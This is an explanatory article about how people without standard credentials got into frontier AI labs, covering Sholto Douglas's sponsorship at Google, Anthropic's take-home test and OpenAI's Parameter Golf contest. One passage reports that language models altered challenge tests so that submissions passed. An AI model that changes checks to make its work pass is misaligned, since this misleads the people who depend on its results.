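# Getting into a frontier AI lab through the backing of a senior researcher

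## How did Sholto Douglas get hired at Google without a graduate degree?

Sholto Douglas is an Australian AI researcher who joined Google in about autumn 2022 from the management consultancy McKinsey. He had studied robotics as an undergraduate and had no graduate degree. He got the job through one engineer, James Bradbury, who noticed his technical questions online, wrote to him and then helped to train him. At Google, Douglas worked on Gemini, the company's family of large AI models, and by March 2025 he had moved to Anthropic.

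Frontier labs are the companies, or parts of companies, that train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's lab, Google DeepMind. Training such a model means repeatedly multiplying enormous tables of numbers on thousands of chips at once. Google designs its own chip for this, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and has had TPUs in its data centres since 2015. The first version had a block of 65,536 small multipliers working side by side, according to an abstract on Google Research's *James Laudon* page. When Douglas began trying to train large models on TPUs, few people outside Google had much experience of it.

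An insider can refer, mentor or sponsor a candidate, though people tend to blur these terms in everyday speech. Someone who refers a candidate recommends that the company consider them, without promising to train or support them afterwards. A mentor teaches and advises, while a sponsor uses their own standing, time or budget to get someone a job or important work. By Douglas's account, Bradbury was both his mentor and his sponsor.

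The main source for this story is Douglas's own account, which he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, a three-hour conversation. Bricken, the other guest, studies the inner workings of AI models at Anthropic. Patel (2024) released the part about their careers as a separate video, *How They Became Leading AI Researchers in Just 1 Year*, on 29 March 2024.

### Nights, weekends and a robot arm

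After his robotics degree, Douglas wanted to study robotics and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what works) at a graduate school in the United States, but he did not get into the programmes he wanted. He worked at McKinsey, and in the first line of his cover letter he wrote that he hoped to learn what people did all day so that he could understand how to automate it.

Douglas did his own research outside working hours. He told Patel that he worked from 10pm to 2am "basically every night", and at least six to eight hours a day on weekends. Counting the late sessions only on weeknights, that comes to between 32 and 36 hours a week on top of a consulting job. He also read papers obsessively across language, vision and robotics, which he thinks gave him a wider view than doctoral students get from specialising in one field.

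Two posts on his blog describe part of the robotics work. Douglas and a collaborator, Tristan Frizza, were rebuilding a published method called learning from play. A person uses a simulated robot arm to play freely with blocks, drawers and buttons for hours. Any stretch of the recording can be a training example. The model is given the situation at the start and end of the stretch, and learns the actions that led from one to the other. Because the stretches overlap, a few hours of play yield millions of examples.

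The two had already failed at this once, in a final-year university class. In *Transfer learning from play and language*, Douglas (2020) traced the failure to the simulator. The time it took to save an image varied, so the interval between recorded actions also varied, and the model could not learn which action produced which result. They had spent weeks improving the algorithm and found the real fault only when they returned to the project.

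By March 2021 the arm could reliably complete more than ten different tasks in a row. Douglas (2021), in *Transfer Learning from Play and Language*, attributed the progress to fixing basic problems. The recorded play included only one touch per object, so the model learned to move on even when it had fumbled. The error score was also misleading, because the model with the best score did worse on the actual tasks. Training had also been stopping too early, because the TPU sessions on Colab, Google's online programming service, usually timed out just before the model would have started to improve. A grant of TPU time from Google later let Douglas compare a range of settings in three days.

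This work was a careful replication, frank about its mistakes. Douglas did it with Frizza, and Corey Lynch, whose papers they were rebuilding, answered their questions, as did Suraj Nair and Eric Jang. Lynch told them that his own team had been interested in a very similar idea. Jang was then a senior research scientist in Google's robotics group. Douglas does not credit any of them with his hiring, but he was corresponding with at least one Google researcher well before Bradbury wrote to him, so he was less of an unknown than the short version of the story suggests.

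An essay on the scaling hypothesis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern changed his direction. The hypothesis holds that AI models will keep getting more capable as their builders add size, data and computing power, without needing a fundamentally new design. Douglas concluded that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. He started on this with a grant from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which appears in the podcast transcript as "Tensor Research Cloud". In the interview he links the grant to this later, larger project, but in March 2021 he had already thanked the programme's team, under an older abbreviation, for supporting the robot arm. He may have had more than one grant, or he may have misremembered the order of events.

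### The message from Bradbury

Douglas asked questions online about how to train one large model efficiently across many TPUs, an engineering problem with few textbook answers. Bradbury, then at Google, saw some of them. As Douglas remembers it, Bradbury wrote that he had thought he knew everybody in the world who was asking such questions, and asked, "Who on earth are you?" Bradbury also looked at the robotics work on Douglas's blog, then suggested a chat and asked whether Douglas would like to explore working with his group.

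The date Douglas joined Google is approximate. Patel opened the 2024 interview with a remark by Noam Brown, a researcher known for an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, that Douglas had been in the field for only a year and a half. The consultancy Global Advisors says in a profile that Douglas joined Google just before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The two accounts are consistent, and they mean he got the job nearly two years after the first of the two blog posts.

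Douglas has not always given the blog the same weight. In the 2024 account, the questions caught Bradbury's eye and the blog helped to confirm the impression. When Douglas spoke to Patel again in *AMA*, a March 2025 question-and-answer episode, he called the blogs that he and Bricken had written only "somewhat relevant" to getting hired. That October he appeared on The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025) and, according to the host's summary, explained why great blog posts sometimes matter more than PhDs, which is a claim about the field in general. The 2024 account is more specific about his own case, and it puts the questions first.

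### An experiment inside Google

Douglas learned the reasoning behind his hiring only later. Bradbury wanted to try taking someone with very high enthusiasm and agency and pairing them with some of the best engineers Bradbury knew. Douglas thinks their manager, whom he calls Brennan, wanted this too. By agency, Douglas means the habit of seeing a problem through without waiting for permission or for someone else to fix the obstacle. On this account, Bradbury expected to have to teach Douglas and had lined up people to do it, so Google was not hiring him as a finished researcher who happened to lack a degree.

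They included Bradbury, Anselm Levskaya and Reiner Pope, who has since left to found a chip company. Douglas calls the first two to three months formative. He mainly learned how much the hardware determines which algorithms are worth trying, and how the algorithms in turn affect hardware design.

Memory gives a simple example. To train a model, the chips first run data forward through its layers, then work backward through the same layers to calculate how each should change. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and in a very large model these do not all fit in the chip's memory. Engineers can discard some of them and compute them again later, which saves memory but slows training. They can also store them in the memory of the ordinary processor (CPU) alongside, as Google's *Leveraging CPU memory for faster, cost-efficient TPU LLM training* (2026) describes.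 Someone who designs a model without knowing about the memory limit may design one that is too expensive to train.

Douglas thinks few researchers are comfortable on both sides of this divide, and being one of them put him in an unusual position. He could tell the people running pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, which of their ideas would suit the machines. Chip designers, who had to decide what to build for three years ahead, came to him to find out what algorithms their chips would have to run, which he admits nobody can predict very well.

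By most accounts the hire worked out. According to Patel, Brown also said that people in AI knew Douglas as one of the most important people behind Gemini's success. Douglas himself thinks that thousands of Google engineers, probably tens of thousands, would do as well as he would on a well-defined task, and that many might do better. He credits his results to choosing important problems that others had left alone because of organisational obstacles, and getting colleagues to help solve them. He traces part of that attitude to McKinsey, where he saw how much doesn't get done because no one takes responsibility for it.

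It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Douglas and how much to his teachers. Bradbury chose someone with exceptional drive and gave him exceptional teachers, and there was no equally driven recruit with ordinary supervision to compare him with. Patel suggested in the interview that bringing a newcomer up to speed on everything at once might work better than hiring from a graduate school, but one good result is not enough to tell whether he is right.

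Patel asked whether they had done it again. Douglas said yes and named Enrique, his closest collaborator, who had not gone to university at all and whom Douglas considers a stronger engineer than himself. But Enrique transferred from Google Search, so he had already passed Google's hiring process and had colleagues there who could vouch for his work. His case supports the idea that close work with a strong team can make up for missing credentials, but it is little evidence about finding strangers on the internet. Google had also trained newcomers before, through a residency programme at its former research group Google Brain. Douglas calls the programme "astonishingly effective" at finding good people without a strong background in machine learning.

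### Friends in high places

Douglas got a second kind of backing once he was at Google, where he sometimes programmed side by side with Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder. Douglas said this happened on particular projects that interested Brin, who worked with other people at other times, correcting Patel's estimate that it took up half of Douglas's days or more. He credited this partly to going into the office every day, which he found surprisingly valuable. One Christmas break, he found the veteran engineers Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat at the office, programming together and telling stories about the early company.

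He says he benefited a lot from being close friends with leaders who cared about the work, and from being able to argue his case to them directly. In an organisation of Google's size, such access can get a stuck decision moving. He warned that this is "the kind of thing you don't want to ever abuse". Arguments should go through the proper channels, and people only occasionally need to go directly to leaders. He gained this access after he was hired, so it didn't help him get the job, but it helps explain how someone so new could have so much influence so soon. An outsider who copies only the online part of his story can't count on the rest.

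### Interviews, references and luck

Bricken, who joined Anthropic after meeting one of its researchers at a conference, said he still had to go through all the standard interviews, and Douglas replied that everyone does. Patel thought this was stupid and asked why a lab wouldn't trust the choice of someone with excellent taste. Douglas said that interviews guard against bias and that a well-designed one should reveal the same ability. Bricken's reason was that some candidates seem great but turn out to be unable to code.

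Bricken also said that interviews yield only so much information and that "we take references really seriously". He works at Anthropic, so this is evidence about Anthropic's practice more than Google's. References matter for anyone without a degree because a respected insider who has seen the candidate's work can vouch for them as a professor otherwise would. Bradbury's interest got Douglas considered and gave him teachers once he arrived, but he still had to pass the same tests as other candidates to be hired.

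This account relies on Douglas's memory, as he told it to a host who introduced both guests as good friends. Douglas knows first-hand about the message, the teaching and the hours he kept. He is reporting what he gathered afterwards about what Bradbury and Brennan had in mind, and he hedges about the manager's part in it. The word "experiment" is his own, but he doesn't mention a sponsor or a bet when he describes how he was hired. Bradbury's conduct fits the definition of a sponsor, though Bradbury may have thought of it as ordinary recruiting with some extra teaching.

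Patel remarked that people tend to attribute their own success to chance and everyone else's to merit. Douglas partly agreed about chance. He said that going to conferences makes luck more likely, and he described his independent projects as a way "to manufacture luck" by trying to do something meaningful enough that somebody would notice. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, similarly told Robert Wiblin about maximising his "luck surface area". Douglas could control how many hours he worked and whether he asked his questions in public, but not whether Bradbury would read them.

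## What kind of work gets an outsider noticed, now that AI can do much of it?

Douglas told Patel in *How LLMs actually think*, their 2024 interview, that people who hire for AI labs look for agency, including a willingness to put yourself out there, and the ability to do something at a world-class level. He cited a paper by Andy Jones and a programming guide by Simon Boehm as examples of visible work, meaning self-directed research, code or writing that strangers can find and judge. He also passed on a story from Jeff Dean about a cold email from Chris Olah. The most recent of these examples dates from December 2022, before AI systems could do much work of this kind.

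### Board games, matrix multiplication and a cold email

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is about scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as it is scaled up. Researchers had already measured such laws for language and images. Jones asked whether they would still hold if the problem grew along with the model. He chose Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, because he could make it harder just by enlarging the board.

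He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised a model's Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess, by about 500 points until the model approached perfect play. Doubling the compute added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the 9×9 board needed over 100,000 times as much as the 3×3. A curve fitted to results from the small boards still predicted the results on the large ones. Someone with a small budget could use this method to learn about experiments they couldn't afford to run.

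Training took about 500 hours of computing on rented consumer graphics cards, or three weeks on a single card. An expert could check the work quickly because Jones published his code, models and data, and because his best players matched a program known to play perfectly on boards of that size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a 2024 paper on the same algorithm, reports that two other researchers, Neumann and Gros, later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

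As Douglas understands it, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to hire Jones as soon as the paper came out. Jones wasn't a complete stranger to them, though. He had a grant from Survival & Flourishing, and he thanked several well-known AI researchers for advice. One was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had suggested an extra experiment. That experiment showed that using ten times more compute in training could reduce the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen.

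Boehm's guide, *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022), is about matrix multiplication, which accounts for almost all the arithmetic in large AI models. He wrote a simple program for an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) and improved it step by step, measuring each version against Nvidia's library. The first version ran at 1.3% of the library's speed and the last at 93.7%.

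Most of the gain came from moving less data. In the worst case, the simple version would fetch 548 gigabytes from the chip's main memory for a job that needs to move only about a quarter of a gigabyte, because its threads keep fetching the same numbers. Boehm arranged the reads so that the chip could combine them, copied blocks of data into a small, fast memory, and had each thread calculate several results from the data it fetched. He took two weekends to reach about 80% of the library's speed and four more to reach 94%. A specialist could judge the work from one table and the published code.

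Douglas called the guide the reference on its subject, and said work like it would make him want to interview the person immediately. He didn't say it got Boehm his job, and Boehm may have written it after he was hired, since it ends by inviting readers to come and work with Boehm at Anthropic.

Olah's own account is longer than the one Douglas heard from Dean, in which one of Dean's most important hires came from a cold email. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Olah said he had left university and won a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue their own projects. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, then treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah cold-emailed labs to ask if he could visit, and gave talks about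 results he describes as very modestly interesting. He spent about a week on one email to the Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio, who offered him a PhD place. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years.

Olah also explained how someone with modest results could stand out. He thinks he may for a time have been the best in the world at combining art and machine learning, though he wasn't an exceptional artist or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning. The combination let him draw unusually clear explanations of difficult ideas. This makes "world-class" an easier standard to meet than it sounds. Boehm, similarly, wrote an unusually good account of how to get close to the performance of Nvidia's library, without beating it.

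All three worked, at little expense, on something the labs cared about at the time, and produced something an expert could assess quickly. Olah fits least well because his audience had to judge a talk, with no score to check. He and Jones also had help from established researchers before the labs hired them, as Douglas did with his robotics work.

### The test that Claude learned to pass

In a short 2021 essay, *AI safety needs great engineers*, Jones, by then at Anthropic, wrote that if you could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine-learning library, the big AI safety labs wanted to interview you that day. Such a pull request was a good signal of ability because it was hard to produce without that ability. AI coding agents have weakened that signal because they can write, run and correct code with little supervision.

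Anthropic's hiring shows how quickly this happened. Tristan Hume, the researcher Bricken met at a conference, helps lead the team that makes Anthropic's models run efficiently. In late 2023 he asked people on Twitter to email the company, and got more promising candidates than it could interview. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026, describes the take-home test he built to sort them. Candidates had four hours, later reduced to two, to make a slow program for a simulated chip finish in as few clock cycles as possible. They could use AI, and didn't need to know anything about deep learning.

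More than 1,000 people completed the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study with little formal experience, but they did well enough on the test that Anthropic was confident in hiring them. The top scorer in the first batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was delaying a launch. A few hours of work on a standard test got these people noticed, much as a famous paper had done for Jones.

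By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's current model. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, beat almost all the human results. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and built a new version of the test that started there.

That version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped where most people do, at what looked like a hard limit on memory speed. When Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found a way around that limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

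Hume didn't want to ban AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and his engineers use AI at work. He also considered requiring candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin, but people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and their best strategy might be to watch Claude work. He then tried a harder problem from his own work, which Opus 4.5 also solved, probably because engineers on many systems had already struggled with it and written about it.

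Finally, Hume wrote puzzles for an imaginary machine with a tiny, awkward instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the one he tried it on, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still outperform it. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. Hume regrets that the new test looks less like the job. He also wondered how long the test would last, and Anthropic has since surpassed the model he tried it on.

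### Below 1,487 cycles

Anthropic released the old test as an open challenge with no time limit. Anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best result when Opus 4.5 launched, could email the company their code and a résumé. Hume wrote that the fastest human solution was still well ahead of anything Claude had achieved.

Later models have gone far past the threshold. *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a community leaderboard, now run by the investment firm Paradigm, that includes a few model runs for comparison. Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in four hours from a single prompt. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, also beat the threshold, but needed 48 hours and repeated attempts. A cheaper experiment, *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, got Gemini 3 Pro to 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3, but it barely improved after that.

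| Run | Time | Cycles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 30 minutes | 2,160 |
| GLM 5.2, single prompt | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, about level with the best human in two hours | a casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the threshold for writing to Anthropic | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| GLM 5.2, repeated attempts | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single prompt | 3 hours | 1,378 |
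| Claude Fable 5, single prompt | 4 hours | 999 |

Paradigm warns that its comparison figures come from single runs and that others may not reproduce them. But the gap is large, with Fable 5 using about a third fewer cycles than the threshold allows. If someone sends Anthropic a 1,450-cycle solution today, Anthropic can't tell from the cycle count alone whether they spent weeks on ingenious work or typed one prompt.

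The task suits machines. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, an engineer's analysis, describes its core as a search through a vast number of ways to choose and order instructions, won by the person or system that finds the best combination. But according to documentation hosted by Mintlify, every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because language models had altered the tests to make the problem easier. Applicants are now asked to prove that they left the tests unchanged, and the same page doesn't guarantee that the threshold will keep up with new models.

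A Paradigm employee praised the challenge as a test of skill with AI tools, in a post quoted by the programmer Prithvish Baidya. That description was reasonable when good scores took long, carefully guided sessions. Now that a single prompt can reach 999 cycles, a person would have to beat that number, or show something besides the number, to demonstrate much skill. Baidya reports that George Hotz, whose company tiny corp develops the machine-learning library tinygrad, offered an interview to anyone who could beat his own software's 1,340 cycles with a "beautiful" pull request worthy of the library. Fable 5 has made that score easy to beat, but an entrant would still have to convince Hotz that the code was good.

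### A contest full of coding agents

OpenAI tried a larger contest, Parameter Golf, in March and April 2026. Entrants competed to build the small language model that best predicted text it hadn't seen. The model and its training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported at the launch that the company Runpod would supply $1 million in computing credits, so entrants didn't need their own hardware. OpenAI might invite top performers to interview. It planned to hire a few junior researchers in June and was open to students and Olympiad winners.

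More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries to OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, according to *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The vast majority mentioned using coding agents. Agents made it easier for newcomers to take part and for people to try speculative ideas, but they also filled the contest with small variations on the leading entries. When an entry broke the rules and scored well, other people's agents sometimes copied the invalid idea and built on it. OpenAI received hundreds of entries on some days, and it built an AI system to decide which ones a person should examine.

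Copying makes it hard to tell who deserves credit for a score, but OpenAI still praised nine entries from the main leaderboard and 15 from a track for experimental ideas, about 1% of the total. One participant, @notapplica, had worked out which earlier improvements mattered and combined them cleanly. The same person used a coding agent to run a bulletin that explained the leading approaches to everyone else. Another, @romeerp, found a new way to represent capital letters in the text. The leaderboard alone would not have shown the judgement and originality that made these two stand out.

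OpenAI said the Parameter Golf contest had been useful for discovering talent, but its review doesn't give the number of people it interviewed or hired. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the contest helped OpenAI find outsiders it would have missed or mainly gave it another look at people it would have considered anyway.

### The advice from 2025

In the March 2025 question-and-answer episode, Patel asked whether people could still be discovered as Douglas and Bricken had been, for instance by tackling an open problem on the code-sharing site GitHub. Douglas answered, "That's still what we look for in hiring." He added that he and his colleagues had read almost all the blogs that discuss AI in depth, and that a high-quality post almost always gets shared and read. However, he can't count the good posts that never reached him, and he was speaking before Opus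 4 beat most of Hume's applicants. The contests of 2026 partly support him, because labs still invite strangers to send in work, but labs can now infer less about a person from a good result.

Two months later, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas and Bricken suggested specific projects to Patel. Douglas wanted papers that build on Jones's work and measure scaling laws for reinforcement learning in language models. Patel had mentioned research from Tsinghua University in which a model without reinforcement learning could answer questions as well as a model with it, given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach the model nothing new, and only make a right answer more likely on the first try. Douglas replied that the researchers had probably used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for the original training. An outsider could follow Jones's approach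 and test at several small scales whether the result changes with more reinforcement learning.

Bricken suggested comparing the internals of different models, or of one model in different states. Researchers can identify some of the patterns inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, but their methods miss others. When a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, does the model rely on patterns that researchers have identified or on ones they have missed?

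Douglas also suggested writing an extremely efficient version of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, for chips made by Google, Amazon or Nvidia. He thought anyone who managed it would have a "pretty high likelihood" of a job offer.

Each new chip reopens this last problem. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100* reports that Boehm's method reached only 4% of the speed of Nvidia's library on a newer Nvidia chip, while new code written for that chip reached 107%. Paradigm's *About the Attention Kernel Challenge* describes another public contest, to speed up one part of the transformer on the same chip. Unfortunately, Hume's experience shows AI catching up with applicants most clearly in writing fast code, so a good benchmark score there may earn less credit than Douglas expected in 2025.

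It is harder to tell how much work remains on the other two projects because neither has a public scoreboard. Labs keep changing their training methods and releasing new models, so some version of each question is probably still unanswered, but anyone starting now should first check what others have published since May 2025. Both projects also require the researcher to decide what to measure and what the result means, and an expert can question those choices.

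### What a person can still show

Hume wrote in January 2026 that his engineers still had plenty to do, but that the work had moved towards difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. An outsider can do some of this in public, for example by finding out why a widely used library gives wrong results, fixing it, and persuading its maintainers to accept the change. An agent may write much of the fix, but the discussion with the maintainers would show whether the person understands it.

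Catching false results has become more useful now that agents produce so many of them. Some Parameter Golf participants made tools to help others check whether their entries followed the rules. Someone who shows that an impressive score came from an altered test has found a problem that at least one agent missed or caused, and others can quickly confirm it.

A record of decisions also helps, especially if it includes what went wrong. Boehm reported trying an optimisation that made no difference and removing it. Douglas's robotics posts described weeks spent improving an algorithm when the fault was in the simulator. An agent can write a plausible account like this after the fact, so the record is worth most when the person can answer questions about it. An interviewer can ask why they tried one approach before another, or what they would expect on a different chip.

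The same applies to cold emails, now that anyone can produce polished prose in seconds. Olah said that 99% of the cold emails he received were terrible, and advised people to choose a researcher who is perhaps a little less famous, read their work closely and ask thoughtful questions about it. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that senders should keep the message short and assume that the reader is busy and may stop at any point. A good question about the recipient's research fits in a few lines, and the sender has to carry on the conversation if the recipient replies.

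## Why would a senior researcher back an outsider, and how much does it help?

A senior researcher who backs an outsider risks scarce time on someone with no record inside a lab. Backing outsiders can be worthwhile even if it usually fails, because one exceptional colleague may contribute more than several ordinary ones. Research on careers and hiring shows that people with senior backing do better on average, but it also suggests that some of them would have done well anyway, since sponsors choose promising people.

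### What the sponsor risks and gains

A sponsor mainly gives up time. In Douglas's first two or three months at Google, Bradbury, Levskaya and Pope taught him in hours they could have spent on their own work. A sponsor may also use up a hiring slot that could have gone to a safer candidate. If the hire fails, colleagues may give less weight to the sponsor's next recommendation. People seem to feel this risk even when little is at stake. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, sent low-paid freelancers daily reports on people the freelancers had recommended, and many wrote back to apologise for work those people had missed.

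In return, the sponsor may get an unusually good collaborator who isn't committed to any one approach. Sponsors may also do better in their own careers. *Career benefits associated with mentoring for mentors* (2013), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that mentors were more satisfied with their jobs and that those who gave career support tended to be more successful. But successful people may simply do more mentoring, and finding out would require studies that follow mentors over time.

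The lab risks only some months of salary and teaching on a hire who may contribute for years. A trial period reduces the possible loss further. Bricken told Patel that he had shared drafts of a paper with Hume, who was excited by it. He then became Hume's resident, a temporary position, before Anthropic hired him full-time. This let Hume watch him work before anyone had to decide on a permanent job.

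### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab can give one place either to an outsider or to a conventional candidate, such as someone with a good doctorate in machine learning. A simple way to compare them is to multiply each candidate's chance of success by the value of success, then subtract the cost. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Outsider | Conventional candidate |
|---|---|---|
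| Chance of success | 15% | 80% |
| Value of success | $20 million | $2 million |
| Cost of hiring and teaching | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected gain | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

The outsider has an 85% chance of failing, but the expected gain is still $400,000 higher than the conventional candidate's. A slightly lower chance of success reverses this result. The two candidates are equal if the outsider's chance is 13%, and at 10% the outsider's expected gain falls to $500,000, less than half the conventional candidate's. No sponsor can judge a stranger's prospects precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

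The table also gives the conventional candidate no chance of being exceptional. If they instead had a 5% chance of being worth $20 million and a 75% chance of being worth $2 million, their expected gain would rise to $2 million, more than the outsider's. An unusual background is therefore no advantage in itself. The sponsor needs some reason to think that this outsider is more likely to be exceptional than the other candidates, by enough to make up for the extra teaching. Bradbury's reason was the unusual questions that Douglas was asking.

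### Why so few people do it

The lab gets most of the benefit when an outsider succeeds, but the sponsor bears much of the burden of backing them. If a sponsor backs three outsiders, each with a 15% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that all three will fail. Few people would keep trying after three failures, even if each choice was sound. If a lab backed twenty such outsiders, the chance that all would fail would be only 4%, as long as one failure didn't make the others more likely.

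Patel argued that labs should do this at scale. He said companies usually leave the search for candidates to recruiters, whereas this method depends on people like Bradbury finding someone and bringing them up to speed, in what he called an "almost aristocratic tutoring sense". He thought if it worked so well, key people should be responsible for doing it, and should look for candidates in open-source projects and on forums. Douglas largely agreed, but said people at the labs already look out for interesting strangers.

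Patel also said that Bradbury's time was worth something like hundreds of millions of dollars, but he gave no basis for this. The figure weakens his case, because the more a sponsor's time is worth, the more it costs to back an outsider. In the invented example, another $500,000 of teaching would make the conventional candidate the better choice. A lab that backed more outsiders would also have to take less promising ones and rely on the same few teachers. It could teach recruits in groups, as fellowships do, but they would get less individual attention than Douglas did.

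### Contests and sponsors

In 1960, the sociologist Ralph Turner distinguished two ways of reaching a high position. In contest mobility, people compete openly and win the position by their own efforts. In sponsored mobility, people who already hold such positions choose who joins them, and nobody can get in "by any amount of effort or strategy" (Turner, quoted in Noël, 1962, *Sponsored and Contest Mobility in America and England*). Sponsors choose early, while a contest delays selection as long as possible, according to the reference entry *contest and sponsored mobility*. Turner thought American education was closer to a contest and English education closer to sponsorship.

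Real systems can mix contest and sponsorship. Noël objected that members of American professions do control who enters, because they set the entry standards, and that English children had to earn their grammar-school places in an exam. Mountford-Zimdars concluded in *Contest and adjustment sponsorship in the selection of elites* (2015) that undergraduate admission to Oxford closely resembles a contest, with some sponsorship. Douglas's route was also mixed, since an insider picked him out early but he still had to pass the standard interviews.

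Turner's terms describe how people are chosen, so researchers have used other measures to study whether being chosen helps them. *Career benefits associated with mentoring for protégeé* (2004), another meta-analysis, found that people with mentors generally did better, but that the effects on objective outcomes such as pay were small. Broader research on career success similarly finds that support from an employer or senior colleagues is more closely related to how satisfied people are than to their salary or promotions. Education and experience are more closely related to salary and promotions.

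These are averages over ordinary workplaces, where a mentor may offer little more than an occasional conversation. Three expert engineers teaching one recruit for months could well have a larger effect. But even the small differences in pay may overstate the effect of mentoring, because mentors may prefer people who are already doing well.

### Writing a paper with a famous scientist

Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, studied coauthorship, a form of contact that leaves a public record. They followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics whose careers began between 1980 and 1998. They defined the top scientists in a given year as the most-cited 5% of each discipline, and checked whether each junior researcher had written a paper with one within three years of first publishing.

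The difference was largest among juniors outside the top tenth of their peers in institutional prestige, number of papers and citations. In the twentieth year of their careers, 27.2% of those with a top co-author were top scientists themselves, compared with 15.7% of those without one. About three-quarters of juniors in the top tenth on all three measures became top scientists, whether or not they had a top co-author. Li and colleagues conclude that juniors at less prestigious institutions have the most to gain.

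Li and colleagues tested whether the famous co-authors had simply chosen better juniors by matching pairs of researchers with similar early records and few early citations. Only one researcher in each pair had a top co-author. Over the rest of the first 20 years of their careers, the researchers with top co-authors received more citations on average, even excluding those to their earliest papers, with an advantage ranging from about 15% in neuroscience to 38% in physics. They also later wrote with more top scientists, so one early opportunity may have led to others.

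A further analysis of the whole sample, allowing for the same early measures, gave a smaller effect. An early top co-author raised the odds of reaching the top by 14% to 19%, depending on the discipline. That would raise the 15.7% success rate of juniors without one to only about 18%. The two calculations cover different groups, so they needn't agree, but the difference suggests that much of the gap between 15.7% and 27.2% was there from the start.

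Li and colleagues think the collaboration itself probably helps, but say they can't rule out that top scientists attract the best students. That is a serious problem, because a professor may notice persistence or good questions long before either shows up in a citation count. A famous co-author may also have been one of many names on a paper and done nothing else for the junior researcher. The sample also includes only people who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so it leaves out anyone who wrote a paper with a famous scientist and then left research.

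### Referrals put to the test

Pallais and Sands could separate the two explanations more cleanly because they did the hiring themselves. In 2013 they recruited freelancers for simple office tasks through oDesk, an online marketplace. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives a total of 1,266 workers in its summary, *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*. Pallais and Sands asked experienced workers to recommend others. They then hired every recommended worker who applied at $3 an hour or less, along with applicants at the same pay who had no recommendation.

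Four months later they created a new firm, with no visible connection to the old one, and offered all of these recruits a job there. The work was to answer questions about three musicians' Twitter accounts every day for five days. Referred workers sent in their answers on 76% of days, 11 percentage points more than the others. When the job ended, 82% of referred workers applied to continue, 20 points more than the others.

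Nobody had recommended these people to the new firm, and their referrers didn't work there, so the gap came from the kind of people referrers choose. Little or none of it was predictable from their résumés. But a referral was a weak predictor for any one person, explaining only about 1% of the variation in whether people submitted work and 5% in whether they wanted to continue.

Pallais and Sands also tested whether backing changes how people work. They sent some referrers daily reports on their friends' performance and hinted that this performance would affect the referrers' own chances of promotion. This made no detectable difference to the friends' work. In another experiment, working with the referrer did make a difference. Pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public service advertisement, and referred workers submitted the same slogan as their partner about 71% of the time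 when paired with their referrer, compared with about 34% when paired with a stranger.

That somewhat supports Bradbury's decision to keep Douglas close and teach him directly. But the oDesk pairs already knew each other, while Bradbury and Douglas had to build a working relationship from scratch.

People recommended by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than people with no referral. Referrers who knew someone well tended to recommend people with fewer degrees and lower past earnings, and those people did somewhat better than expected from their résumés, although the evidence for this was weaker. Someone without a degree may therefore gain most from a backer who is good at the job and has seen their work closely.

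These were short, routine jobs that rewarded diligence. The referrers' previous jobs on oDesk had paid $237 on average. AI research depends far more on judgement, and a lab risks much more on each hire, so the effects may not be the same size there. The referrers also did much less for the people they referred than a sponsor does.

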